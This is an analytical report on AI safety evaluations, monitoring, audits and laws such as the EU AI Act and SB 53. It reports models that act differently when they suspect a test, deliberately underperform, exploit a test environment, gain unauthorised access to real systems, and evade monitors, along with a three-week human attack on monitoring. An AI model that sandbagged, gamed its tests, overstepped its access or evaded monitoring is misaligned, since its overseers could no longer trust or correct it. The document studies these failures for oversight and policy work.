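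Outside review has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says the review questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR had taken a similar position on Opus 4.6.

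Later measurements have not removed the difficulty. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports an analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during audits. In 43% of transcripts, the analysis linked a concrete choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. The 29% for Mythos Preview is not comparable because it measured suspicion alone. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect of awareness on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how far to discount the good results.

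### Monitoring as a second line of defence

Anthropic relied on monitoring as well as alignment. It expected its monitoring to catch most kinds of serious misbehaviour inside the company, except deliberately poor work, which can look like ordinary error. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system. The best attack strategy designed by a person almost always evaded it, but Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to find such weaknesses unless told about them.

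Anthropic also argued that a model that attacked at all would probably attack more than once, giving the monitors several chances. If a model has many good opportunities and attacks on each independently at the same rate, the chance that it attacks exactly once is at most about 37%. Anthropic emphasises the other 63%, in which the model either never attacks or attacks at least twice. But at the rate that gives this maximum, about 37 of those 63 percentage points are cases with no attack. When the model does attack, it attacks only once about 58% of the time (0.37/0.63). The calculation therefore shows that a model could not count on attacking exactly once, but not that a model that attacked once would usually attack again, unless it attacks at a higher rate.

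The two defences can also fail together. Using invented numbers again, suppose a model has a 2.6% chance of being misaligned after the assessment, and monitoring stops 80% of harmful attempts. If every misaligned model makes an attempt, the chance that one gets past monitoring is about 0.5%. But a misaligned model that passed the assessment by hiding its intentions is more likely to evade monitoring. If monitoring stopped only 20% of attempts by such models, the chance would be about 2.1%.

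These arguments were tested outside the laboratory in the summer of 2026, when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier system cards, and the second closely resembles the pattern in Mythos Preview. The assessments had therefore found a real fault, much as OpenAI's internal tests did when GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority, but Anthropic had been less successful at containing it. Mowshowitz points out that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that Anthropic noticed only when it later reviewed its records.

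IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic found no evidence that the models in these incidents pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. The article describes the company's October filing for a stock market listing, in which Anthropic also warns that increasingly capable models have become better at circumventing oversight and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment.

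### High and moderate assurance

Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, has argued that AI companies are unlikely to have high-assurance safety cases ready in time. Such a case would have to show that the risk from very powerful systems is extremely low. For the Mythos Preview assessment to lower the invented 5% to one in a thousand, it would need to catch about 98% of misaligned models. Demonstrating that rate directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 150 independent exercises without a failure (0.98 to the power of 150 is about 0.05), each with a model that resembled the real danger. Anthropic had run four exercises and failed one of them.

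Several weaker kinds of evidence could together achieve the same reduction if they were independent. Three such checks that each caught 75% of misaligned models would together miss about 1.6% of them. But audits, tests of concealment and monitoring can all fail against a model that is better at hiding its misalignment than its developer thinks, so multiplying their error rates would make the case look stronger than it is.

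The reply to Greenblatt is that a company may not need such high assurance for every decision. Moderate confidence can justify a limited release with reversible effects, especially if a less careful developer would otherwise release a similar model. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to few customers, had people check important work, and could withdraw the model, all of which limited the harm a mistake about its alignment would cause. Moderate confidence would be a poor reason to let a much more capable model run critical research without human review, because the likely harm would be greater and the evidence about the model's intentions weaker.

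Anthropic accepted much of this in April. It said that a much more capable model with similar tendencies would probably pose a higher risk, and that it would have to improve its safeguards faster to keep the risk low. It also warned that conclusions about one model's alignment do not automatically carry over to the next, because alignment is very sensitive to the details of training. An inability result does not automatically carry over to a more capable model either, but a developer can at least expect a weaker version of the same model to remain below the threshold. It cannot assume that a small change in training will leave the model's inclinations unchanged.

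## Company evaluation reports and the effect of rewarding low scores

Developers run most dangerous-capability evaluations on their own models, and a reassuring result lets them release a model sooner and with cheaper safeguards. This matters because a score depends on the testing setup as well as the model. GPT-4 Turbo went from almost nothing to full marks on the same hacking tasks once it had better tools. A developer can therefore change a score without changing the model, and it usually has a reason to prefer a lower one.

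The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The paper distinguishes four forms, which call for different remedies.

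### Four ways a score loses its meaning

In the basic set-up, a regulator has a goal G but can see only a measure M, and permits anything that scores above a chosen limit. In dangerous-capability testing, G is the model's true ability to do harm and M is its test score. The direction is reversed, so the developer may go ahead with ordinary safeguards if M stays below the limit.

The regressional form requires only random error. If M equals G plus noise, the models with the lowest scores will include some that scored low by chance. Suppose true ability averages 50 points across models, and both true ability and the test's error have a standard deviation of 10. A model that scores 30 then has an expected ability of 40. If the limit is 35, the model passes, although there is about a 76% chance that its ability is above the limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an article on the theory of AI agents,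 describes this form as the easiest to beat, because anyone who knows the size of the error can correct for it with Bayes' rule.

In the extremal form, selection pushes the measure into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. People learned what a low score means from weak models, which failed at nearly everything. A model that writes excellent software but scores close to zero on questions about weapons is outside that experience. It may lack the knowledge, it may be refusing to answer, or the evaluators may have set up the test badly. Bayes' rule helps less here because nobody has data on how scores relate to ability in the new range.

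Causal Goodhart effects occur when someone changes a measure without affecting the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher changes students' grades, which doesn't improve their learning. A developer could similarly remove from the training data the few papers that a biology test draws on. The model would become less able to answer those questions and its score would fall, but it might still help with every method the test left out.

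In the adversarial form, a second party has goals of its own. It may have had them all along, as when a model deliberately underperforms to avoid being restricted. Or the regulator may have created them by offering an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a supposed British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes. A policy that requires expensive safeguards for models with high scores similarly creates an incentive to produce low ones.

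### Why it is easy to fail a test

A developer wants high scores on ordinary benchmarks and low scores on dangerous-capability tests, and the low scores are easier to get. A model has to solve the problems to score high on a mathematics benchmark, but it can score low on a hacking test just because it lacked a tool, had only one attempt at each task, or was given tasks that happened not to cover what it is good at. If the score is still high, the developer can decide that the threshold was too strict.

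Published scores can be biased even if every engineer is honest. Suppose a formatting error causes a model's correct answers to be marked wrong. On a mathematics benchmark, the low score disappoints everyone, so an engineer looks for the cause and fixes it. But nobody has a strong reason to look for the same error in a weapons test shortly before a launch, because the company was hoping for a low score. If engineers investigate surprisingly high scores more often than surprisingly low ones, the published results will be too low on average.

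The incentive for low scores is weaker when the safeguards are already in place, as they were for Claude Opus 4, because a high score then has little downside. A company may even gain from a reputation for powerful models. OpenAI, for example, publicised Astra's exploits two days before it began releasing the model.

### What the 2025 reports left unexplained

In spring 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all cited dangerous-capability evaluations as grounds for releasing models. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the reports in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025). He found that the companies seldom explained why their results, which were often high, indicated safety.

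His clearest example is o3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT agent. OpenAI wrote that several biology evaluations indicated its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would cross its High threshold. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI described the first as close to saturation because o3 did so well on it, and o3 matched or substantially beat the human experts on the other three.

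A reader who saw only these four results would probably have guessed that o3 was over the threshold. OpenAI placed it below and, according to Stein-Perlman, did not explain why or what result would have changed that conclusion. The saturated test, on which the best models all score near the maximum, could not show which side of the threshold o3 was on. It has much the same fault as a wind gauge described by Manheim and Garrabrant, which reads too low whenever the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

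OpenAI could have argued that knowledge alone may not be enough to make a biological weapon. The later laboratory trial of novices suggests as much, so the conclusion that o3 was below the threshold may have been right. But if the tests cover only what is necessary, a model that passes all of them could still be harmless or dangerous, and only a failure is informative, because it shows that the model lacks something it would need. Once o3 had passed, OpenAI's conclusion needed other evidence, such as an uplift study. Under Anthropic's rule for inconclusive results, the lack of that evidence would have called for the stronger safeguards, which OpenAI adopted as a precaution in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent.

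Scores on tests of AI research depended heavily on who ran the tests and how. On part of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the previous version, informally known as Sonnet 3.6. METR had already measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The gap between the two evaluators (0.30) was ten times the gap between the two models (0.03). Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman allows that there may have been a good reason for the difference, but thinks Anthropic should have given it.

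The same Google DeepMind model's score on the company's only AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts at each task instead of one. Which figure is more relevant depends on how the model is used. Someone who can run many attempts and easily tell which one worked gets something close to the higher figure. Much AI research allows this, since a researcher can often measure directly whether a program runs faster.

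OpenAI and Anthropic reported only single attempts on tasks of this kind. Anthropic had once planned to give its models ten attempts, reasoning that a model that succeeds a tenth of the time can probably be improved without much difficulty. For such a model, making ten independent attempts instead of one raises the chance of at least one success from 10% to about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Stein-Perlman found similar gaps elsewhere. OpenAI considered its models safe in cybersecurity partly because they did not solve enough professional-level hacking challenges. But it did not say how many would be enough, and its research agent, Deep Research, solved 70% of them without internet access. To support its claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro and weapons, Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison. The model's cybersecurity scores did look low enough to be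 reassuring, though the company had not said what score would be too high.

Anthropic comes closest to changing its standard after seeing the result. In its report on Sonnet 3.7, it called a biology benchmark saturated and said it no longer considered the benchmark valid for ruling out danger. In its report on the Claude 4 models, it did not repeat this and said only that the models were below the threshold. Stein-Perlman called two of its other limits "absurd", including one in the uplift study where no model could have reached the upper limit.

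He chose these examples because they were striking, and he says outsiders lack the information for a systematic analysis. The examples show that the reports had serious gaps, but not how far the average score was from the truth. In a comment under the post, one reader defended the high thresholds, arguing that real work requires a long memory and learning on the job, which the tests hardly measure, so a model might beat experts on the tests and still be of little practical use. That may well be true, but it is up to the companies to make this argument, and anyone who accepts it should also stop treating small differences between test scores as informative.

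Stein-Perlman was too pessimistic in doubting that evaluation results would affect companies' decisions much. Anthropic had just put Opus 4 under stronger protection because of inconclusive results. OpenAI later paused work on Astra after tests raised the possibility that it was Critical.

### What changed by 2026

The three companies have each answered part of the criticism in later publications. Google DeepMind set out a full argument for one risk in its inability case on scheming, which outsiders reviewed in 2026. When OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, it included a definition of that level and test results that readers could compare with that definition. This is a great improvement on the o3 report, although a finding of danger is easier to explain than a finding of safety.

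Anthropic became more open about tests that had not worked. It reported that its evaluations of AI research were saturated for Claude Opus 4.6 and that it had relied on a staff survey instead. According to the second part of Mowshowitz's review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic also conceded that it had failed to bring out the model's full ability on a test of choosing the best moments for rare harmful actions, badly enough to reduce confidence in the result. Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations for deliberate underperformance. This check would catch a model that refused a task or wrote down its intention to do badly, but probably not one that simply gave a worse answer.

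Anthropic's regular Risk Reports are meant to contain threat models, evidence, and reviews of past decisions, which is much of what Stein-Perlman had asked for. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic promised only to "work towards" regular outside review of the reports, and he reads the 2026 policy as dependent on trusting the company.

Outsiders also need to see when a company changes a commitment. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article from the time of Opus 4's release, suggested that the company had dropped an early promise about ASL-4. Its writer later added a further response from Anthropic and a clarification. Anthropic's page of policy versions did not explicitly highlight the change, but the company had disclosed it in a marked-up PDF linked from that page, where few people would look.

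### Twelve frameworks, scored

A report on a single model can only apply the standards in the company's safety framework, and almost any result will satisfy a vague framework. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' management of AI risk, scored the frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The reviewers scored each company on every criterion, and for each of the 780 scores they gave the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

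Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The reviewers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of decisions about risk | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
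| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Dangerous-capability thresholds fall mainly under the last heading, analysing risk. A company that adopted every good practice in the industry would score only 39% there, the lowest such score under any heading, though companies could improve their governance greatly by copying one another. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them, so a company could decide what the words meant after seeing the results. In many frameworks, companies wrote only that they "may consider" a step as important as a pause. Several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards together without any company breaking its own rules.

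The reviewers acknowledge that low marks against the standards of nuclear power are not surprising in so young a field. They also warn that they scored whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, that the scoring involved judgement, and that a company may do more or less than it has written down. The review is therefore open to a causal Goodhart effect, because a company could raise its score by adding sentences to a document and changing nothing else. The reviewers hope that public scores will encourage companies to improve, but the same incentive could lead companies to write for the score, and the reviewers would then need to check practice as well as text. Some laws now refer to these frameworks, which adds to the pressure.

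### Anthropic's advice on valid tests

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) described many evaluation suites at the time as limited indicators of capability or safety. On 13 November 2026 the company published a longer set of recommendations. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes their central point, that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic applied this to the common claim that a model is safer than its predecessor, which means only that the model scored better on tests somebody built.

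*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging AI evaluations, is largely about construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. It also covers several other aspects of validity. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing, which the two RE-Bench scores for Sonnet 3.6 plainly lacked. External validity is whether a result carries over to other settings, such as from a written exercise to a laboratory. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the score. Goodhart effects belong in this last category, because a test that is valid in every other respect can stop being valid once a company's launch depends on it.

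Anthropic gives the refusal rate as an example of poor construct validity. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores well on a test that counts refusals but doesn't help a person in crisis. Tests of safeguards have the same weakness as tests of dangerous capability, because a model can score well by doing less. Anthropic's remedy is to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful compliance, so a model that refuses everything scores badly on the first.

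It also recommends simulated conversations in place of single prompts. Business Standard reports that a model fails such a test if it gives an inappropriate response at any point, which makes the test considerably stricter. If a model has an independent 5% chance of a bad response at each of five turns, it would fail a single-prompt test 5% of the time and the whole conversation about 23% of the time. It further recommends using questions that the model cannot have seen in training, reporting statistical uncertainty, and recording the set-up so that others can reproduce the result. Anthropic also wants developers to check AI graders against human experts. When it tested how well a model could judge proposals for safety research, the model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases.

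The advice is mostly about how models respond to people, and Anthropic says that safety evaluations should measure whether responses make harm more or less likely instead of simply testing what a model can do. That is sensible for a product with working safeguards, but a developer that argues from inability still needs the older tests of capability. The most useful recommendations for those tests are the ones on reproducibility and uncertainty. If Anthropic and METR had both recorded their full set-ups, readers could have seen why one got 0.21 and the other 0.51.

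### Weak testing and deliberate gaming

Stein-Perlman, SaferAI and the companies' own reports together leave little doubt that evaluations have suffered from weak elicitation, missing or impossible thresholds, and saturated tests that companies continued to cite. Deliberate gaming, in which a company weakens a dangerous-capability test to pass it, is so far a prediction, and neither Stein-Perlman nor SaferAI reports a confirmed case. The confirmed cheating in this field is by models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited METR's test environment.

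People inside the companies have made serious complaints of another kind. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". As quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he objected to the company's pace and culture but did not allege that anyone had falsified a test. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had just held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

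A hurried team with an optimistic culture is likely to make the same errors as a dishonest one, stopping elicitation too early and accepting the low score. An outsider who sees a test with one attempt per task and no tools cannot tell whether the company was saving money, was short of time, or knew what a better test would find. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that deliberate gaming doesn't happen. The company's motive matters for assigning blame and deciding how closely to watch it, but doesn't change how dangerous the released model is.

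Robinson's remedy was for AI companies to draw on the safety expertise of other fields. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz agrees about the culture and further argues that no reasonable set of rules can stop people determined to game them. That is probably true of the most determined people, but the documented failures look more like haste and wishful thinking than fraud, so rules that make careless testing visible could still do a lot of good.

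### Private questions and fixed thresholds

Keeping test questions private is the simplest of the usual proposals. It prevents the causal form of the problem, in which a developer trains only the tested knowledge out of a model. It also stops models from memorising answers, though this matters less here because memorised answers make a model look more dangerous. Private questions don't fix weak elicitation, because a model with no tools and one attempt will fail them as easily as public ones. They also make it harder for outsiders to judge the questions' quality.

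Fixing the threshold before the test would have directly addressed the o3 problem. OpenAI would have had to say in advance what score on a troubleshooting test counted as dangerous, then either accept the result or explain publicly why it had changed its mind. Stein-Perlman thinks this sort of explanation should be easy for companies to provide, while better elicitation and real accountability would be harder.

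A fixed threshold is not enough by itself. Anthropic had a fixed limit for the uplift study, but no model could have reached it. Even when a threshold is reachable, a developer can stay below it by testing weakly, and it has more reason to do so when more depends on the result. The developer would therefore also have to fix the tools, the number of attempts, the token budget and the stopping rule. Ideally, it would also run a positive control on a model known to have the ability.

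Anthropic gave up fixed tests in 2024 partly because they might miss new risks. This is a fair objection to fixing tests for years, but a weak one to fixing them for a single model a few weeks before testing begins. Medical researchers register their plans before each trial, as Hong and colleagues did for the laboratory study of novices, and can still report unplanned findings if they label them as unplanned.

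### Auditors with access

Someone outside the company still has to check that it followed the plan. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors test one system, mostly through the kind of interface customers use, and largely take the company's word for the rest. At the second, they see some of the model's internal workings, interview staff and repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations. The third gives them full access to every model over several years, and the fourth adds unannounced inspections and hardware checks.

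| Level | Length | Cost | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months or more | About $1 million or more | Careless testing; selective reporting of favourable results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
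| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. AAL-1 auditors can already run their own private tests, which most outside evaluators have not managed to do. But an AAL-1 audit would miss abilities that only sophisticated elicitation reveals, and insufficient elicitation was one of the main faults in the 2025 reports. An AAL-1 audit of Meta's original hacking tests might easily have confirmed that GPT-4 Turbo scored close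 to zero.

AAL-2 fits the documented problems much better. Auditors who repeated the RE-Bench evaluation with their own methods would probably have noticed that a better set-up more than doubled the score, and they would have seen which results the company left out. AAL-2 auditors would also use access to the model's internal workings to look for sandbagging. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies agreed on standard methods and on ways to protect their secrets. The cost is small for a company that plans to spend billions on computing.

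Both of these levels would miss most deliberate gaming. AAL-3 is the first that would catch most of it. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 at best, and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. For now, outsiders may be able to detect careless testing, but they would need luck or a whistleblower to discover a determined fraud.

Even an honest and competent audit can mislead if it covers the wrong model. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company has many models, including internal ones with fewer restrictions, and that auditors may examine the best-behaved one. Small changes after the audit, such as a new tool or a looser filter, can also make its conclusions outdated within days. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings expire automatically when those conditions change.

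An auditor that the developer chooses and pays may hesitate to report a result that could lose it the next contract, and developers could look for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and an official body to inspect the auditors. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit.

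Competitors are less likely to be lenient for the sake of a contract. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it and Anthropic had run their internal safety tests on each other's public models that summer. Each had a commercial interest in finding the other's faults, which reverses the usual incentive. However, two companies that expect to repeat the exercise may learn to go easy on each other. The exercise covered misalignment, jailbreaks and similar behaviour. Testing for dangerous capabilities this way would be harder, because a rival would need a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and few developers would want to give that to a competitor.

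## Laws that require evaluations, and what compliance shows

When company safety policies were voluntary, developers chose their own dangerous-capability tests and decided what counted as a bad result. Laws in the European Union and California now require the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks and report how they did so. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious safety incident. None of these laws requires developers to prove that their models are aligned. The laws differ mainly in whether developers must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable or only disclose how they manage it.

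### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* applies to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. The article sets no pass mark, doesn't require an outside audit and doesn't mention alignment.

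Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice or by showing the Commission that they comply in another adequate way. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is much more detailed than the article. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

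For each of the four, the provider has to define measurable risk tiers based on capability, though it may add propensities or risk estimates to the definitions. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider must also describe the safeguards each tier requires and justify why using the tiers this way keeps the risk acceptable.

OpenAI's scale for cybersecurity ends at Critical, which GPT-6 Astra has reached. Read literally, the Code's rule about an unreached tier would require a provider in that position to define a further level, which Mowshowitz suggested OpenAI should perhaps do anyway.

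Providers decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that they must set their criteria in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. The Code is somewhat looser. A provider must have its framework in place at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, but may update it later if it records how and why. A provider can therefore still change a threshold when that is convenient, but the regulator can see the change.

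### The safety margin

When the provider compares a model with its criteria, it must leave a safety margin for improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that someone might bypass. Suppose a provider believes a model becomes dangerous once it can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks. If better tests might bring out another 15 percentage points and later improvements might add 10 more, the provider should act at 35%.

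The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be, and sometimes no reasonable margin would be enough. A margin wide enough to cover GPT-4 Turbo's improvement on Meta's hacking tasks would have put nearly every model over the limit.

Improving the test is the better remedy, and the Code's requirements for this are quite demanding. Providers must elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and reduce the chance that the model underperforms on purpose. Evaluators need enough time, and the suggested minimum for most methods is 20 business days. They also need enough staff to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is.

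### When a provider can no longer show inability

The Code sorts models into tiers by capability, but it does not make inability a condition of release. A provider whose model has reached a dangerous tier may not proceed while it judges the risk unacceptable, but it can restrict access, add safeguards and then assess the risk again. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra by combining refusals with restricted access. The more a provider relies on a safeguard to argue that the risk is acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard, including against jailbreaks and attempts to train it away.

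Before release, the provider normally sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and give the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, so it is in effect a safety case. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) credits the Code with turning the Act's general duties into concrete standards. The Code is concrete about how a provider must assess risk, but much less so about how much risk it may accept, because it sets no numerical limit and lets providers express their estimates in words such as "moderate" or "unlikely".

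The Code lists "misalignment with human intent" among the propensities that can create systemic risk, and names misalignment as a possible cause of loss of control. Providers must evaluate what their models tend to do as well as what they can do, and describe the principles each model is meant to follow. But no clause requires them to show that the model reliably follows those principles. A provider can instead argue that the model is too weak to escape control, or that its safeguards would contain it. The provider needs evidence of alignment only if neither argument is good enough.

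Capability tiers are poorly suited to assessing the risk of loss of control, which depends heavily on a model's propensities. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra could easily have fallen into the same tier, although OpenAI considered only GPT-6 Astra fit for release. The Code partly compensates by requiring the decision about acceptable risk to take into account all evaluation results, including those on propensity.

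### Outside evaluators and two exemptions

Signatories must normally have independent evaluators test the model as well. Such testing is narrower than an audit, since an evaluator can test a model without checking whether the company followed its own rules. A provider may go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

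It may also skip them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. This gives providers another reason to want low scores, which risks a Goodhart effect. The reference model can be one released before the Code was published in July 2025, and such a model need not have gone through the Code's full assessment. As some protection against abuse, the provider must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

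The second exemption, which concerns theft, frees a provider from the Code's security requirements if its model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is a relative inability argument, since a thief would gain little that he could not already get for free. The argument holds even if the downloadable model is dangerous, because the theft would add little to the existing danger. Qualifying for the exemption therefore does not show how large that danger is.

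### SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is a lighter law. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

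The law requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and uses third parties to assess risk. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. The law prescribes no test or threshold, and it doesn't forbid the release of a model that has crossed a threshold. A developer could probably comply by publishing a vague threshold, a summary placing its model below it, and a statement that no outside evaluator took part.

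The duty to follow the framework turns a company's promise into a legal obligation, and the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for a breach. A developer may weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that honestly reports a low score from a poor test would probably not violate this rule.

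The law deals with misalignment mostly after something has gone wrong. A developer's framework must cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight inside the company. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Other reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. These definitions may not cover the break-ins by Claude models in 2026, since Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade oversight. The EU Code fits such cases better because it gives providers five days to report that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

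| Requirement | Article 55 | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Yes, including adversarial testing | Yes, of capabilities and propensities | No particular test; the developer follows its own framework |
| Published framework | No | Full version to the AI Office; a public summary where necessary | Yes |
| Argument that risk is acceptable | Not explicitly | Yes | No |
| Outside check | No | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | No, but the developer must disclose any outside involvement |
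| Evidence of alignment | No | Tests of propensity, but no proof of alignment | No |

### The audit gap

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that laws of this kind depend on claims nobody can check with present methods. They call a safety claim "fragile", even if it is true, when an independent party cannot reproducibly check it or when the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it.

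Seth and Sankarapu's central argument is that behavioural tests cannot detect hidden objectives, because a model that conceals a goal whenever it is tested gives the same answers as a model without that goal. They accept that such tests are adequate for measuring bias or showing that a capability is present. But they include "bounded catastrophic capability" among the claims the tests cannot support, which would rule out most inability arguments. That goes too far, because repeated failure under strong elicitation is evidence of inability.

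They tried to measure the problem by coding 21 instruments. Seventeen are national or international rules and guidelines, and the other four, which include the companies' voluntary frameworks and a vetoed Californian bill, SB 1047, are there for comparison. For each instrument they recorded what a developer must produce, what that assumes about the model, and what evidence the instrument accepts. They then judged how much access to the model the evidence presupposes, on a scale of five levels:

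- **Behavioural.** The evaluator sends the model prompts and reads its answers.
- **Outside-the-box.** The evaluator also sees documents about the model.
- **Grey-box.** The evaluator can examine some of the model's internal activity.
- **White-box.** The evaluator has the weights, the training data and access to the training process.
- **State-embedded.** A government body uses legal powers to inspect the model.

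They compared this level with the access that organisations such as METR and AISI routinely had in 2024 and 2025. The audit gap is the difference between the two. An instrument is green if evaluators already have enough access, amber if better access arrangements could close the gap, and red if the necessary access is not in use at scale. Their table has 16 amber rows, three red and one uncoded. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, is partly green because it mostly covers properties that ordinary tests can measure.

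### Testing the coding on two laws

Seth and Sankarapu checked four of the 21 rows against the legal texts, including the rows for Article 55 and SB 53. They coded Article 55 amber and SB 53 red, although they judged that both accept the same kinds of evidence, behavioural tests and documents. Evaluators also have the same access under both laws, so by Seth and Sankarapu's own definition the two should have the same gap.

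The difference arises because Seth and Sankarapu write that SB 53 requires developers to make claims about catastrophic risk, including the absence of hidden objectives. The statute doesn't require this. A developer has to summarise whatever assessments it made under its own framework, and it could truthfully report that it had found no reliable way to look for hidden objectives. Their red rating is therefore based on a more ambitious law than the one California passed. They also say that SB 53 dropped civil penalties, but the bill provides for them.

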